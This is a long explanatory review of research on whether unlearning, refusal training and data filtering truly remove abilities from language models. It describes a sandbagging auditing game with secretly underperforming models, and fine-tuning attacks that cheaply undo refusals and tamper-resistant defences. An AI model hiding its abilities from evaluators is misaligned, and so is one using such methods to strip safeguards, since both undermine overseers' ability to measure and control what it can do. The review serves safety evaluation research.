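Detecting that a model has hidden abilities is harder than removing the restriction on them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest organised by the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and the AI company Anthropic. One team prepared five models, of which two secretly underperformed and three were harmless decoys with odd behaviour. The other team had 160 hours to tell them apart without training them. It classified one model correctly and wrongly flagged all three decoys as underperforming. With another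 80 hours and permission to fine-tune the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

Fine-tuning on one correct example from the relevant test restored the full performance of every locked model. It sometimes raised the scores of harmless models too, so an increase didn't prove that a model had a hidden ability. Fine-tuning on examples from other tests, or training the model not to refuse, did not reliably restore performance, so an evaluator who tried only those methods could have wrongly concluded that the ability was missing.

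Locked models are an imperfect substitute for models that lost or hid an ability in some other way, and Taylor and colleagues warn that the ability may be easier to recover from locked models. Researchers are now trying locks that are harder to remove. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) adds circuit breaking to a password lock and assumes that the evaluator doesn't know the password.

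### Looking for facts that nobody retaught

If a model answers correctly after being fine-tuned on the restricted subject, the training may have uncovered old knowledge or taught it again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, separated these explanations by using facts that don't help predict one another. For example, a model usually can't work out the year of one historical event from the year of an unrelated one.

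Researchers suppressed a set of facts with an unlearning method, retrained the model on 628 questions from the set and tested it on 157 others. The retraining hadn't included the facts in the test, so a large recovery had to come from knowledge that was still in the weights. To check this reasoning, they tried the same procedure with invented people and random birthdays on a model that had never seen them. That model's best score was 31.2 per cent, not far above guessing.

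The results were very different for knowledge from pretraining. For all three unlearning methods the researchers tested, the retrained model recovered at least 88 per cent of the original model's accuracy. That figure is the ratio of the two models' scores, not a restored share. For example, if the original model scored 50 per cent on a four-choice quiz, a retrained model with 88 per cent of its accuracy would score 44 per cent. If unlearning had lowered the score to 25 per cent, the level expected from guessing, then 19 of the 25 lost points would have returned, a restored share of 0.76. On either measure, most of the knowledge would still have been there.

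Deeb and Roger define exactly what truly removing information from a model would require. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning had truly removed that date, then, apart from random variation in training, the final weights would be the same as if the organization had been founded in 1949 and the training data had reflected this. They write this condition as *I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0, meaning that the weights after unlearning, *U*(*θ*), contain no information about the answer, *Y*.

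They also checked whether their test could find facts they had deliberately hidden. They taught a model random birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then suppressed the facts by changing only the second half, so the first half still held them. Accuracy fell from 98 to 35 per cent, then rose to 83 per cent after retraining on other birthdays.

An unlearning method could still pass the test by hiding each fact in a different part of the model, so that recovering some facts wouldn't help recover the others. The test is also hard to apply to skills, because programming, unlike a set of dates, can't easily be divided into two halves that don't help with each other. Newly taught facts are a poor substitute for older knowledge, because two of the three unlearning methods seemed much more thorough on the random birthdays than on knowledge from pretraining.

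*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) later supported the main finding. It examined six unlearning methods and found that they tended either to leave the knowledge recoverable or to damage the model too broadly.

### Why a failed attack proves less than a successful one

If a tester removes a restriction for $200, anyone with the same access can do it for $200 or less, even if other testers later fail. A failed $200 attempt doesn't show that removal costs more than $200, because a different method might work for $20.

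The highest restored share that testers find is a lower bound on what an attacker with the same budget could achieve, because testers try only some of the methods the attacker could use. More testing at that budget can raise this figure, but only correcting a measurement error can lower it.

Repeated failure to break a restriction is still some evidence that it holds. Suppose a tester picks 40 settings at random and none of them works. If 7.2 per cent of all possible settings worked, there would be only a 5 per cent chance of missing them all, so the tester can be fairly confident that the true figure is lower. But if it were only slightly lower, an attacker who tried 100 random settings would almost certainly find one that worked. Real attackers can also do better than random search by learning from their failures and sharing what works, and the test doesn't cover methods that nobody has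 invented yet.

When a restriction appears to hold, testers can check their technique by running the same procedure on a locked model. If they recover the hidden ability there but not in the restricted model, poor technique is a less likely explanation. They can also compare the restricted model with one that never learned the subject. If both learn it equally slowly, the restricted model probably had little knowledge left to uncover. Neither comparison turns the lower bound into a guarantee, but a developer can accurately report that the methods tried, up to a stated level of effort, restored no more than a stated share of the ability.

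Such a statement also needs a date. In February 2026, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues called a method named Triplet a leading defence in the abstract of the first version of *TamperBench*. The abstract of the later, fuller version doesn't mention Triplet and reports that current defences of this type largely fail when testers search systematically for effective attacks. Both abstracts could be correct, since the best defence in a comparison may still be too weak to rely on.

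## Why a little further training brings back suppressed abilities

When a restricted ability returns after very little training, the model probably had it all along. If a model's score on a specialist biology quiz doubles after training on ten texts that leave out the specialist material, most of the knowledge must already have been in its weights. Results like this suggest that refusal training and ordinary unlearning mostly hide abilities rather than remove them. But some skills are quick to learn, so a fast recovery means little until researchers have something to compare it with.

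### A wrapper around an old ability

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, asked what happens to an ability when someone fine-tunes a model to do something else. Fine-tuning might delete the old ability, make the model rely more on a different one, or leave the old ability in place and add a small step, which they call a "wrapper", that changes its result.

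The researchers worked with very small models whose abilities they could control. One model learned in pretraining to count letters in strings, and nearly all its practice was with the letter *a*. They then fine-tuned it to count the letter *b*, using strings that always contained exactly one more *b* than *a*. The model could get every answer right by counting the *a*s as before and adding one. A model that does this computes *g*(*f*(*x*)), where *f*(*x*) is the old count for a string *x* and *g*(*n*) = *n* + 1 is the wrapper. It still counts *a*s, although it appears to have learned to count *b*s instead, so it will answer five for a string with four *a*s and nine *b*s.

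Several kinds of evidence pointed to a wrapper. When the researchers deleted 5 to 15 neurons (the network's computing units), the model got better at counting *a*s again and worse at its new task. Deleting parts of a network can't teach it to count, so the ability must still have been there. A simple readout trained on the activity of the model's middle layers could also often recover the number of *a*s, although the model no longer gave it as its answer.

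The researchers also trained the model to count *a*s again and compared it with one that had previously learned only to count *b*s. If pretraining had included plenty of both letters, the old ability came back within 100 to 1,000 steps. In the hardest case it took about 3,000. The comparison model needed about 4,500 steps and learned the task only with larger weight adjustments at each step. The difference between 3,000 and 4,500 steps is modest, so the case for a wrapper depends on all these results together.

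A more realistic experiment used models that write short English stories. The researchers fine-tuned them to avoid plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. For comparison, they also trained a model whose pretraining data contained no twists to write them. At the start, an AI classifier found twists in 12 per cent of the stories from one of the fine-tuned models, and in the same share from the comparison model. After 30 training steps, the figure was 56 per cent for the fine-tuned model and 31 per cent for the comparison model. After 300 steps, the figures were 69 and 44 per cent. By 3,000 steps, the comparison model had caught up.

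Nearly all the published percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, so each may come from as few as 16 stories, and any single comparison is noisy. But the researchers tried six versions of the fine-tuning, and all six models outperformed the comparison model at both 30 and 300 steps.

Jain and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities. Their experiments support this for small models and the small adjustments typical of fine-tuning. When they made each adjustment larger, the old ability sometimes faded. A developer could in principle remove an ability by training more aggressively, but this could damage the rest of the model.

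### Telling a hidden ability from a missing one

These experiments suggest several ways to find out whether a restricted ability is still in a model.

| Test | If the ability is hidden | If the ability is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on the restricted subject | It returns much faster than a model that never had it can learn it | Both models learn at about the same rate |
| Train on material that doesn't contain the answers | It may return | It stays away |
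| Delete a few neurons or weights | It may return | It stays away |
| Read the activity of the middle layers | The answers may be there | The answers are missing |

Here too, a negative result proves less than a positive one. If deleting a few neurons restores the ability, the model certainly still had it, but if the ability doesn't return, the tester may have deleted the wrong neurons.

Training on unrelated material, as Deeb and Roger did, avoids the need for a comparison model, but it is difficult to decide what counts as unrelated. The dates of separate historical events are clearly unrelated, but a text on ordinary cell biology might help a model work out something about viruses.

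### How a small adapter changes a large model

If a restriction is a thin layer over an old ability, a small change to the model should be enough to undo it. Adapters, which turn a table of weights *W* into *W* + *BA*, show how small a change can be. The width of the thin tables *B* and *A* is the adapter's rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table, a rank-8 adapter has a *B* with 4,096 rows and 8 columns and an *A* with 8 rows and 4,096 columns:

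- *W*: 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights
- *B* and *A* together: (4,096 × 8) + (8 × 4,096) = 65,536 weights
- Adapter as a share of *W*: 65,536 / 16,777,216 = 1/256, or about 0.4 per cent

The product *BA* is as large as *W*, so an adapter can alter every number in *W*, but not independently. When 4,096 numbers arrive from the previous layer, *A* reduces them to 8, and *B* turns those 8 into 4,096 outputs, which the model adds to the output of *W*. A rank-8 adapter can therefore change the model's activity in only eight independent directions at that point. Eight may be plenty to undo a restriction that depends on one or two directions, but too few to teach the model a whole new field.

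A smaller adapter is easier to train and share. Training software keeps several extra numbers in memory for each weight it adjusts, so adjusting 256 times fewer weights can make training possible on a much cheaper computer. At two bytes per number, this adapter takes up about 131 kilobytes, compared with 34 megabytes for *W*.

Training an adapter with 0.4 per cent as many weights as the full model takes far more than 0.4 per cent of the computation, because every example still has to pass through the whole of *W*, and so does the error signal on its way back. Finding good examples takes no less effort than it does for full training, and running the finished model takes no less computation.

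Adapters nonetheless remove refusals about as well as full fine-tuning does. When Hossain and colleagues trained their 21 open-weight models on harmful examples, the average harmfulness score at the most damaging settings was 0.81 out of 1 with adapters and 0.82 when they adjusted all the weights.

### Refusals that weaken during ordinary fine-tuning

The best-known early evidence that refusals are fragile comes from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that they could alter only through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published. Both models had already been through extensive safety training.

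To measure the effect, they wrote 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that the two companies prohibited. None of the requests appeared in the fine-tuning data. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the percentage of answers that received a 5.

| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama 2, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
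| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Harmless instructions, first collection | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Harmless instructions, second collection | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| Harmless questions about images | Not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because the researchers placed different standing instructions before the requests. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo took only 10 harmful examples and cost less than $0.20, while the developers had used thousands or even millions of examples for safety training. The models also answered kinds of harmful requests that the 10 examples hadn't covered. The effect should have been much narrower if the examples had taught the models new harmful skills one at a time.

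The results for harmless data matter more to someone like the clinic's engineer, who isn't trying to remove the model's restrictions. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may lose what it learned in safety training, or that training it to be helpful may weaken its tendency to refuse. Both explanations fit the wrapper account. Ordinary instruction datasets consist almost entirely of requests the model should carry out, so training on them rarely rewards the model for refusing.

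Fine-tuning on harmless data consistently weakened both models' refusals more on malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than on other prohibited subjects. A company that rechecked its model with only a few questions about weapons could easily conclude that the refusals were intact.

Adding examples of refusals to the harmless data helped only partly. With GPT-3.5 Turbo and the first collection, it lowered the harmfulness rate from 31.8 per cent to about 20, still well above the original 5.5. Adding 1,000 of these examples worked no better than adding 250.

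Both models are now old, but later open-weight models have the same weakness. Hossain and colleagues found it in Meta's Llama 3, Alibaba's Qwen3 and models from Mistral. The 8-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3 had an average harmfulness score of 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after hostile tampering. The 70-billion-parameter version reached 0.93 after one kind of hostile fine-tuning.

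Within the Llama family, models trained to follow instructions were slightly more harmful after tampering than those that weren't. Both groups refused at similar rates, but the instruction-trained models seemed to give better answers to harmful requests. General improvements in a model can therefore make the loss of its refusals more serious, even when the refusals are no easier to remove.

All these models came out before 2026, so the scores are weak evidence of how much effort the newest ones would take. Wallace and colleagues reported that OpenAI's much larger gpt-oss-120b also lost nearly all its refusals when the company tried to remove them. No comparable test has found a widely used open-weight model whose refusals withstand determined fine-tuning.

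### Unlearning undone by a handful of examples

Refusal training isn't meant to remove knowledge, so its failure is not very surprising. Unlearning is meant to, and *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tested whether it does. The paper compared two unlearning methods with a form of refusal training on the same 7-billion-parameter model. One unlearning method scrambles the model's internal activity when a hazardous subject comes up. The other penalises the model for giving correct answers on that subject.

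They measured knowledge with 1,273 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology. Because a model that refuses to answer may still contain the knowledge, they ignored its written reply and scored the option it gave the highest probability. The original model got 64.4 per cent right. They then fine-tuned each restricted model on 10 examples from a general biology collection that excluded the hazardous material.

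| Restriction | Score when restricted | After 10 examples | Restored share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning that scrambles activity | 29.9% | 61.6% | 0.92 |
| Unlearning that penalises correct answers | 29.5% | 52.7% | 0.66 |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 57.0% | 0.80 |

The restored shares are calculated from the published scores. Training on 1,000 examples from the same collection fully restored the suppressed abilities in all three models. General knowledge fell by less than two percentage points after the 10-example training, so it did little damage to the models' other abilities.

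Ten texts on general biology can't contain the answers to hundreds of specialist questions. They may help a model reason about a few, but that is far too little to explain a jump of more than 30 points. More plausibly, the training disturbed whatever was blocking the model's existing knowledge. Further training also undid the activity-scrambling method more completely than it undid refusal training, although the method's designers intended it as the stronger protection.

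Łucki and colleagues also recovered knowledge without retraining. They raised the activity-scrambling model's score to 64.7 per cent, about the same as the original's, by cancelling certain directions in the model's activity while it ran. Deleting 0.9 per cent of the same model's weights raised its score to 54 per cent. These results closely resemble those Jain and colleagues got by deleting neurons from their letter-counting model, although the model here was far larger and its restriction was deliberate.

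In the original model, the researchers could read correct answers from the internal activity of the middle layers onwards. In the activity-scrambling model, even the best layer gave only 31.8 per cent accuracy, not far above guessing. An evaluator relying on this method would have concluded that the knowledge was gone, yet further training on 10 examples brought nearly all of it back.

The method that penalises correct answers held up better under most of these tests, and the researchers see signs that it removes knowledge more deeply. But it also lowered the model's score on a broad test of general knowledge from 58.1 to 52.1 per cent, while the activity-scrambling method lowered it to 57.1. Some of its apparent durability may therefore come from damage to the model.

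In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested eight unlearning methods on the 8-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3. They limited every fine-tuning attempt to 16 steps and at most 128 examples. The original model answered 70 per cent of the hazardous biology questions correctly, and unlearning lowered this to between 24 and 32 per cent. After the most effective tampering, accuracy returned to between 57 and 71 per cent for seven of the eight methods.

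Circuit breaking had the best balance between removing the hazardous knowledge and keeping other abilities. It lowered the quiz score to 26 per cent, but tampering raised it to 66 per cent, restoring 91 per cent of the lost score. For six of the eight methods, a single training step restored more than 25 percentage points.

The exception was a model trained with a method designed to resist tampering, whose score rose only from 28 to 36 per cent. But this model had trouble writing fluently and scored 0.12 on a conversation test, against 0.78 for the original. Che and colleagues therefore don't count its resistance as a success.

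Some of the researchers' fine-tuning used papers on the restricted subject, so it could have retaught the model a few facts. The case for hidden knowledge here depends on the speed of the recovery, since a single step on 64 examples is very little training for a field of biology. In other attempts, the researchers used only encyclopaedia text. With the results from general biology texts, this makes reteaching an unlikely explanation for most of the recovery, at least in models of this size.

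Hidden knowledge can also be a problem when outsiders can't change the weights. Che and colleagues saved 65 versions of the models at several stages of unlearning, and compared fine-tuning with five ways of recovering knowledge through the model's input alone. The better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best of these five methods on 64 of the 65 versions. It also matched or beat a separate set of inputs, which the UK AI Security Institute had kept from most of the team, on 60 versions. The developer of a closed model can therefore fine-tune it to get a cautious estimate of what an inventive user might one day extract through prompts.

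### A mathematics model that stopped using tools

A model can also lose an ability when nobody intended to restrict it. Goedel-Prover-V2 writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. Its developers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model, on 1.79 million examples of formal mathematics. The resulting model was very good at proofs but almost unable to use tools, even when told to.

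*Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (Chung, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss with a standard test of tool use, in which a model has to write correct requests to services such as weather reports, databases and file systems. Qwen3-32B scored 89.4 per cent on the main part of the test, and the specialised model scored 4.6 per cent.

They then fine-tuned the specialised model on 100 examples of a model searching a library of theorems before writing a proof. Its score rose to 83.8 per cent, a restored share of 0.93. The training also raised the number of difficult mathematics problems the model solved from 40 to 48 out of 186, with 32 attempts at each.

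The researchers argue that the earlier training had suppressed tool use without destroying it. If the model had been learning from scratch, more examples should have helped, but it scored 83.5 per cent with 1,000 examples and 80.2 with 18,000. The examples also involved only one tool, yet the model's score on questions where it had to pick the right tool from several rose from 9 to 92.5 per cent. It's hard to see how those examples could have taught it to choose between tools.

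Another of their arguments is weaker. They stress that the tool requests in the 100 examples were in a different format from those in the test, which used JSON, a common way of writing structured data. But in the example they publish, the request is JSON inside a pair of tags. The model may have needed to generalize less from the examples than their description suggests.

The study also lacks the comparison that Jain and colleagues made. Nobody gave the same 100 examples to a similar model that had never learned to use tools. A capable model might quickly learn to write a request in a fixed format, which is a fairly simple skill. Because the model also had to choose between several tools, suppression is the better explanation, but a comparison model would show how much of the recovery was new learning.

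"About 100 examples" also understates the work involved, although it does show how little information the model needed. The researchers started with roughly 250,000 problems and had one model make the searches while another wrote the proofs. They kept 18,000 successful results and chose the 100 from those, favoring varied searches and proofs that made good use of the theorems found. During training, the model went through each example 128 times.

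The model also did not regain all of its earlier judgement about when to use tools. Part of the test checks whether a model leaves tools alone when none of them is suitable. Qwen3-32B did so 80 per cent of the time, and the specialised model did so 95.8 per cent of the time, mainly because it hardly ever used tools. After training on the 100 examples, the figure fell to 21.7 per cent. All the examples showed a model using the tool, so the retrained model had learned to call one almost whenever it could. Reviving a restricted ability may similarly fail to restore the caution that used to go with it.

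The result can't be applied directly to deliberate restrictions. The mathematics training was not meant to remove tool use, whereas a developer who wanted to remove it could train against it specifically and test whether it returned. The study covers one model family and an ability that was strong to begin with. A general habit such as calling tools may also be easier to recover than thousands of separate facts. On the other hand, the ability survived training on 1.79 million examples, which is far more than most unlearning involves.

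The study is most relevant to proposals to make AI safer by keeping systems narrow. AlphaFold, Aguirre's example of a narrow system, never had general abilities that someone could revive. But a narrow product made by specialising a general model may retain such abilities. It may fail every test of tool use at release and pass most of them after a customer fine-tunes it to search a library.

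## Restrictions designed to survive further training

Most restrictions that developers add to a finished model leave its knowledge in place, and a little more training can make that knowledge available again. Researchers have tried two ways to make restrictions more durable. One is to tamper with the model repeatedly during its safety training and adjust it until the tampering stops working. The other is to leave the restricted subject out of the training data, so that an attacker has to teach it from the beginning. The first method produced striking results, but they mostly weakened when other people repeated the tests. The second has done better, but the best evidence for it comes from fairly small models and a fairly small attack.

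### Rehearsing the attack

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Destructing Models*, gave an early version of the rehearsal approach. A pretrained model gives anyone who fine-tunes it a head start, whatever the task. They wanted to take that head start away for harmful tasks only, to the point where an attacker "would rather start from scratch". For an attacker with *n* training examples, they define it as

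head start(*n*) = best score from the released model − best score from a random model

A random model is a network with untrained weights. The attacker's head start is the gap between the released model's score on a harmful task and a random model's, after each is fine-tuned on the same number of examples with the best method the attacker has the resources to try. If 50 examples take the released model to 80 per cent and a random model to 60, the head start is 20 points. A self-destructing model should reduce it to zero or below.

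The training that aims at this has two loops, one inside the other:

1. In the inner loop, the algorithm copies the model and fine-tunes the copy on the harmful task for a few steps, as an attacker would.
2. It measures how well the copy performs the harmful task after each step.
3. In the outer loop, it returns to the original weights and adjusts them so that the same attack would have gone worse. The same adjustment rewards the model for doing well on a permitted task, because otherwise the easiest solution would be to wreck the whole network.
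4. It also improves the simulated attacker, so that the model doesn't learn to resist only a feeble one.
5. It discards the copy and starts again.

Refusal training corrects the model as it behaves now. This procedure corrects it for how it would behave after an attack.

In a very small experiment, Henderson and colleagues tried to preserve a miniature language model's ability to identify people's occupations from their professional biographies while blocking its ability to guess their gender. They first replaced the pronouns, because otherwise even a model with random weights could learn to guess gender from ten examples. After 50,000 rounds of training against simulated attacks, an attacker did about as well starting from the blocked model as from a random one. Simulated attacks of 16 steps were enough, even though the actual attackers trained for up to 1,000. An older technique, which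 tries to erase the information without simulating an attack, made no difference.

A developer who uses this method has to know the harmful task in advance and collect examples of it. The researchers didn't test whether blocking one dataset protects against a similar one. They studied only attackers with little data and left those with plenty for later work.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied the idea to the 8-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3. Their method, TAR (short for "tampering attack resistance"), starts with an ordinary restriction and then hardens it. The inner loop runs simulated attacks of 64 fine-tuning steps. The outer loop adjusts the original weights, *θ*, to reduce the total

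*a* · *R*(attack(*θ*)) + *b* · *K*(*θ*)

Here attack(*θ*) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and *R* is a penalty that grows as the attacked copy regains the unwanted ability. *K* is a penalty that grows as the model gets worse at harmless text or as its internal activity on that text drifts from the original model's. *a* and *b* set the balance between the two penalties. Calculating exactly how a change in *θ* would carry through 64 steps of training takes a great deal of computation, so as an approximation, TAR calculates the correction that would help the attacked copy and applies it to *θ*.

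A lot depends on the choice of *R*. Henderson and colleagues had rewarded their model for making the attacker's error as large as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the error rose sharply in the first few steps of each attack and then fell again, so an attacker could succeed by continuing to train. They got better results by rewarding the attacked copy for spreading probability evenly over all possible next words. After enough rounds, the simulated attacks failed from start to finish.

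They then attacked the finished models with up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning, many of which the rehearsal had not included. The table gives accuracy on four-choice quizzes, where guessing scores 25 per cent. The restored shares are calculated from the published scores.

| Subject | No defence | TAR, before attack | TAR, average after attack | TAR, worst attack | Restored share, average and worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
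| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 68% | 0.17 and 0.94 |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 38% | −0.07 and 0.49 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 36% | 0.22 and 0.54 |

The averages are an improvement on those of models with any of four other biology restrictions, which averaged between 61 and 66 per cent after the same attacks. The worst cases matter more to an attacker, however. Eight of the 26 attacks raised the biology score above 40 per cent, and one restored it almost fully. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that their method worked unevenly against adapters and against some training settings unlike those used to train it. They think developers can fix these weaknesses one at a time.

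Making a restriction durable also reduced the model's general knowledge more than an ordinary restriction does. The biology version of TAR lowered the model's score from 67.3 to 54.7 per cent, while the other four methods lowered it by about two points each. The version that protected refusals was less effective. After tampering, 63.9 per cent of attempts to get harmful answers succeeded, compared with 72.5 per cent for a model with ordinary refusal training.

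### Why the resistance wears off

Other researchers soon re-tested TAR, including a team led by Xiangyu Qi, whose earlier work had shown how few examples it takes to undo refusal training. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes to the random seed, training software, schedule, prompt wording or data were enough to overturn the original conclusions about TAR and a related defence. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their own comparison partly because Qi's re-test and one by Che and colleagues had found that models trained with it resisted fine-tuning poorly, produced poor text and lost unrelated abilities. The original paper had claimed that attackers couldn't remove the safeguard even after hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. That is true of many of the attacks it tested, but not of attacks in general.

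Zloczower and colleagues asked what happens when an attacker uses the same attack but trains for longer. They surveyed 15 defences, including TAR, and found that each assumes a limited attacker. Some, for example, protect the model against small changes to its weights, and others against a short simulated attack. The developer has to settle on these assumptions before releasing the model, after which an attacker can train it for as long as they choose.

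Suppose a defence keeps a model safe as long as its weights stay within a distance of 5 from their released values, and each training step moves them by at most 0.01. The defence then covers the first 500 steps. An attacker who takes steps of the maximum size in the same direction leaves the protected region at step 501, where the defence no longer applies. The developer could widen the region, but the attacker can always take more steps.

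The researchers tested this in practice by applying six of the defences to four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Some of the defences are designed to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. Others let it learn but are designed to make its general ability collapse at the same time. The researchers ran the attack at three training speeds, with three passes through the same harmful examples, and checked the models at 21 points along the way.

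In all 72 runs with a defended model, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama 3.1 at the fastest training speed, the defences made almost no difference by the end of the run. The six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528.

The 72 increases varied in size, and the smallest was only 0.022. One defence kept the harmfulness of a model called Zephyr below 0.07 throughout, but the defended model was already much less capable than the undefended version at release (0.425 against 0.664 on a short test of general ability). The same defence on Qwen3 let harmfulness rise at the fastest speed, but general ability fell from 0.455 to 0.255, so the attacker would have ended up with a poor model. On Llama 2, a different defence failed while general ability improved.

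The study used a single random seed for each run, and the six defences it tested didn't include TAR. The Zephyr result could still fail under a longer attack than the study tried. Protection can last longer than its rehearsal, at least in a miniature model with one simple task to block. Henderson and colleagues found that 16 steps of rehearsal protected such a model for up to 1,000 steps of attack, but nobody has shown the same for a model that people would want to use.

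Attackers may not need long training runs. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that defences built to withstand fine-tuning can fail against tampering that takes less effort.

### Leaving the subject out

Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining, which makes it the natural stage to withhold a subject. O'Brien and colleagues ran the fullest public test of this idea with the biology models they built for *Deep Ignorance*.

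The first stage of their filter searched the training documents for terms on a list that a language model had drawn up from 24,453 specialist documents. About 92 per cent of the training documents passed this stage and were not checked further. The second stage used a classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, so it could pass a school text that had failed the word search for mentioning pathogens several times. The whole process took about a day and a half on 80 specialised chips.

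The team trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The first 500 billion came from general web text, and the last 50 billion included more instructional and specialist material. For one filtered model, the team used the word search alone in both phases. For another, it used the word search alone on the first 500 billion tokens and both filtering stages on the last 50 billion, which cut the share of documents removed in the second phase from 9.36 to 4.96 per cent. The team repeated a little of the text for the filtered models so that every model trained on the same amount.

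For comparison, the researchers applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. They also tried adding a step that disturbs the model's activity during training to bring out the unwanted ability, then trains against whatever appears.

The researchers checked for side effects with exam questions in 53 subjects outside biology, school and college biology questions, and tests of common sense and reading. Filtering caused no apparent overall loss outside biology. A model could score 46 per cent on the original hazardous-biology quiz by always picking the longest answer, so the researchers dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. For the harder format, they used 1,076 questions.

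O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the models' biology knowledge by fine-tuning them on specialist text for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, twice by adjusting all the weights and twice with adapters. The filtered models resisted this better than the models with circuit breaking. The researchers report a more than tenfold improvement over earlier defences.

The filtered models did worse in only one kind of tampering test, in which the researchers disturbed the models' internal activity while the models answered ordinary multiple-choice questions. The same disturbance didn't work in the harder format, so it may have brought out skill at multiple-choice tests rather than knowledge of biology. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model helped against this attack, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning together with supplied documents.

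### How much is 300 million tokens?

The attack's 305 million tokens are about 0.055 per cent of the 550 billion used in the original training, or one for every 1,800. The attack went through its text twice, so the text itself was only about 150 million tokens long. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a very large amount. Anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run several thousand more at little extra cost.

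Testing stopped at 305 million tokens. The models had not given way by then, and nobody knows whether they would have at 400 million or 40 billion. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) instead describes 305 million tokens as the amount needed to recover the lost performance, and concludes that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. Its estimate of about $50 for a single run looks reasonable, since four runs took roughly 17 hours on two chips. But that is the cost of the attack O'Brien and colleagues tried, and a successful one might cost $500 or $50,000.

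O'Brien and colleagues argue that an attacker's main obstacle is getting the data. They report that the collection they used cost more than $200,000, and infer that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help. This argument is somewhat persuasive, because dangerous material should be harder to assemble than a harmless stand-in. But the $200,000 also covered quizzes, so it is a poor guide to the cost of the text alone.

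### Repeating the test on other models

Maiwald and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning could restore what data filtering had kept out of protein language models, which learn patterns in the building blocks of proteins much as a text model learns patterns in sentences. Developers of biological models already rely on such filtering. For example, the training data of Evo 2, a model of genomes, leaves out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The researchers trained models of between 8 million and 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins, then fine-tuned the filtered models on those proteins.

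Filtering worked selectively, and it had more effect on larger models. One test measured the correlation between the models' predictions about mutations and laboratory measurements, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 with it. For other proteins, it rose equally in both cases. But most of the loss was in one family of viruses, and some other families were barely affected.

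Restoring the lost performance cost at most about $80. In the largest model, full recovery took no more than 1.3 billion tokens, about 0.4 per cent of the 315 billion used in pretraining. That is seven or eight times the share at which O'Brien and colleagues stopped. Protein sequences and scientific prose are too different for a direct comparison, but the result is a reason to expect that a longer attack on O'Brien and colleagues' biology models would have got further. Protein databases are also public, so someone attacking a protein model avoids the data costs that might protect a text model.

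Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tested whether a developer can do better than filtering alone. They trained text models from scratch, with medicine standing in for a dangerous subject, and removed the fifth of the training text that was most medical. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added a step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They then measured how many tokens of medical papers each model had to be trained on to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives the results in millions of tokens. Token filtering removes individual medical words and passages and keeps the rest of the document.

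| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then unlearning | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, relearning took about 20 times as long after suppression during pretraining as after document filtering alone. O'Brien and colleagues had tried something similar by adding documents with false biology to the training data, but found no convincing benefit. In some cases, their models' quiz scores even went up. Pushing a model away from real documents seems to work better than teaching it wrong facts.

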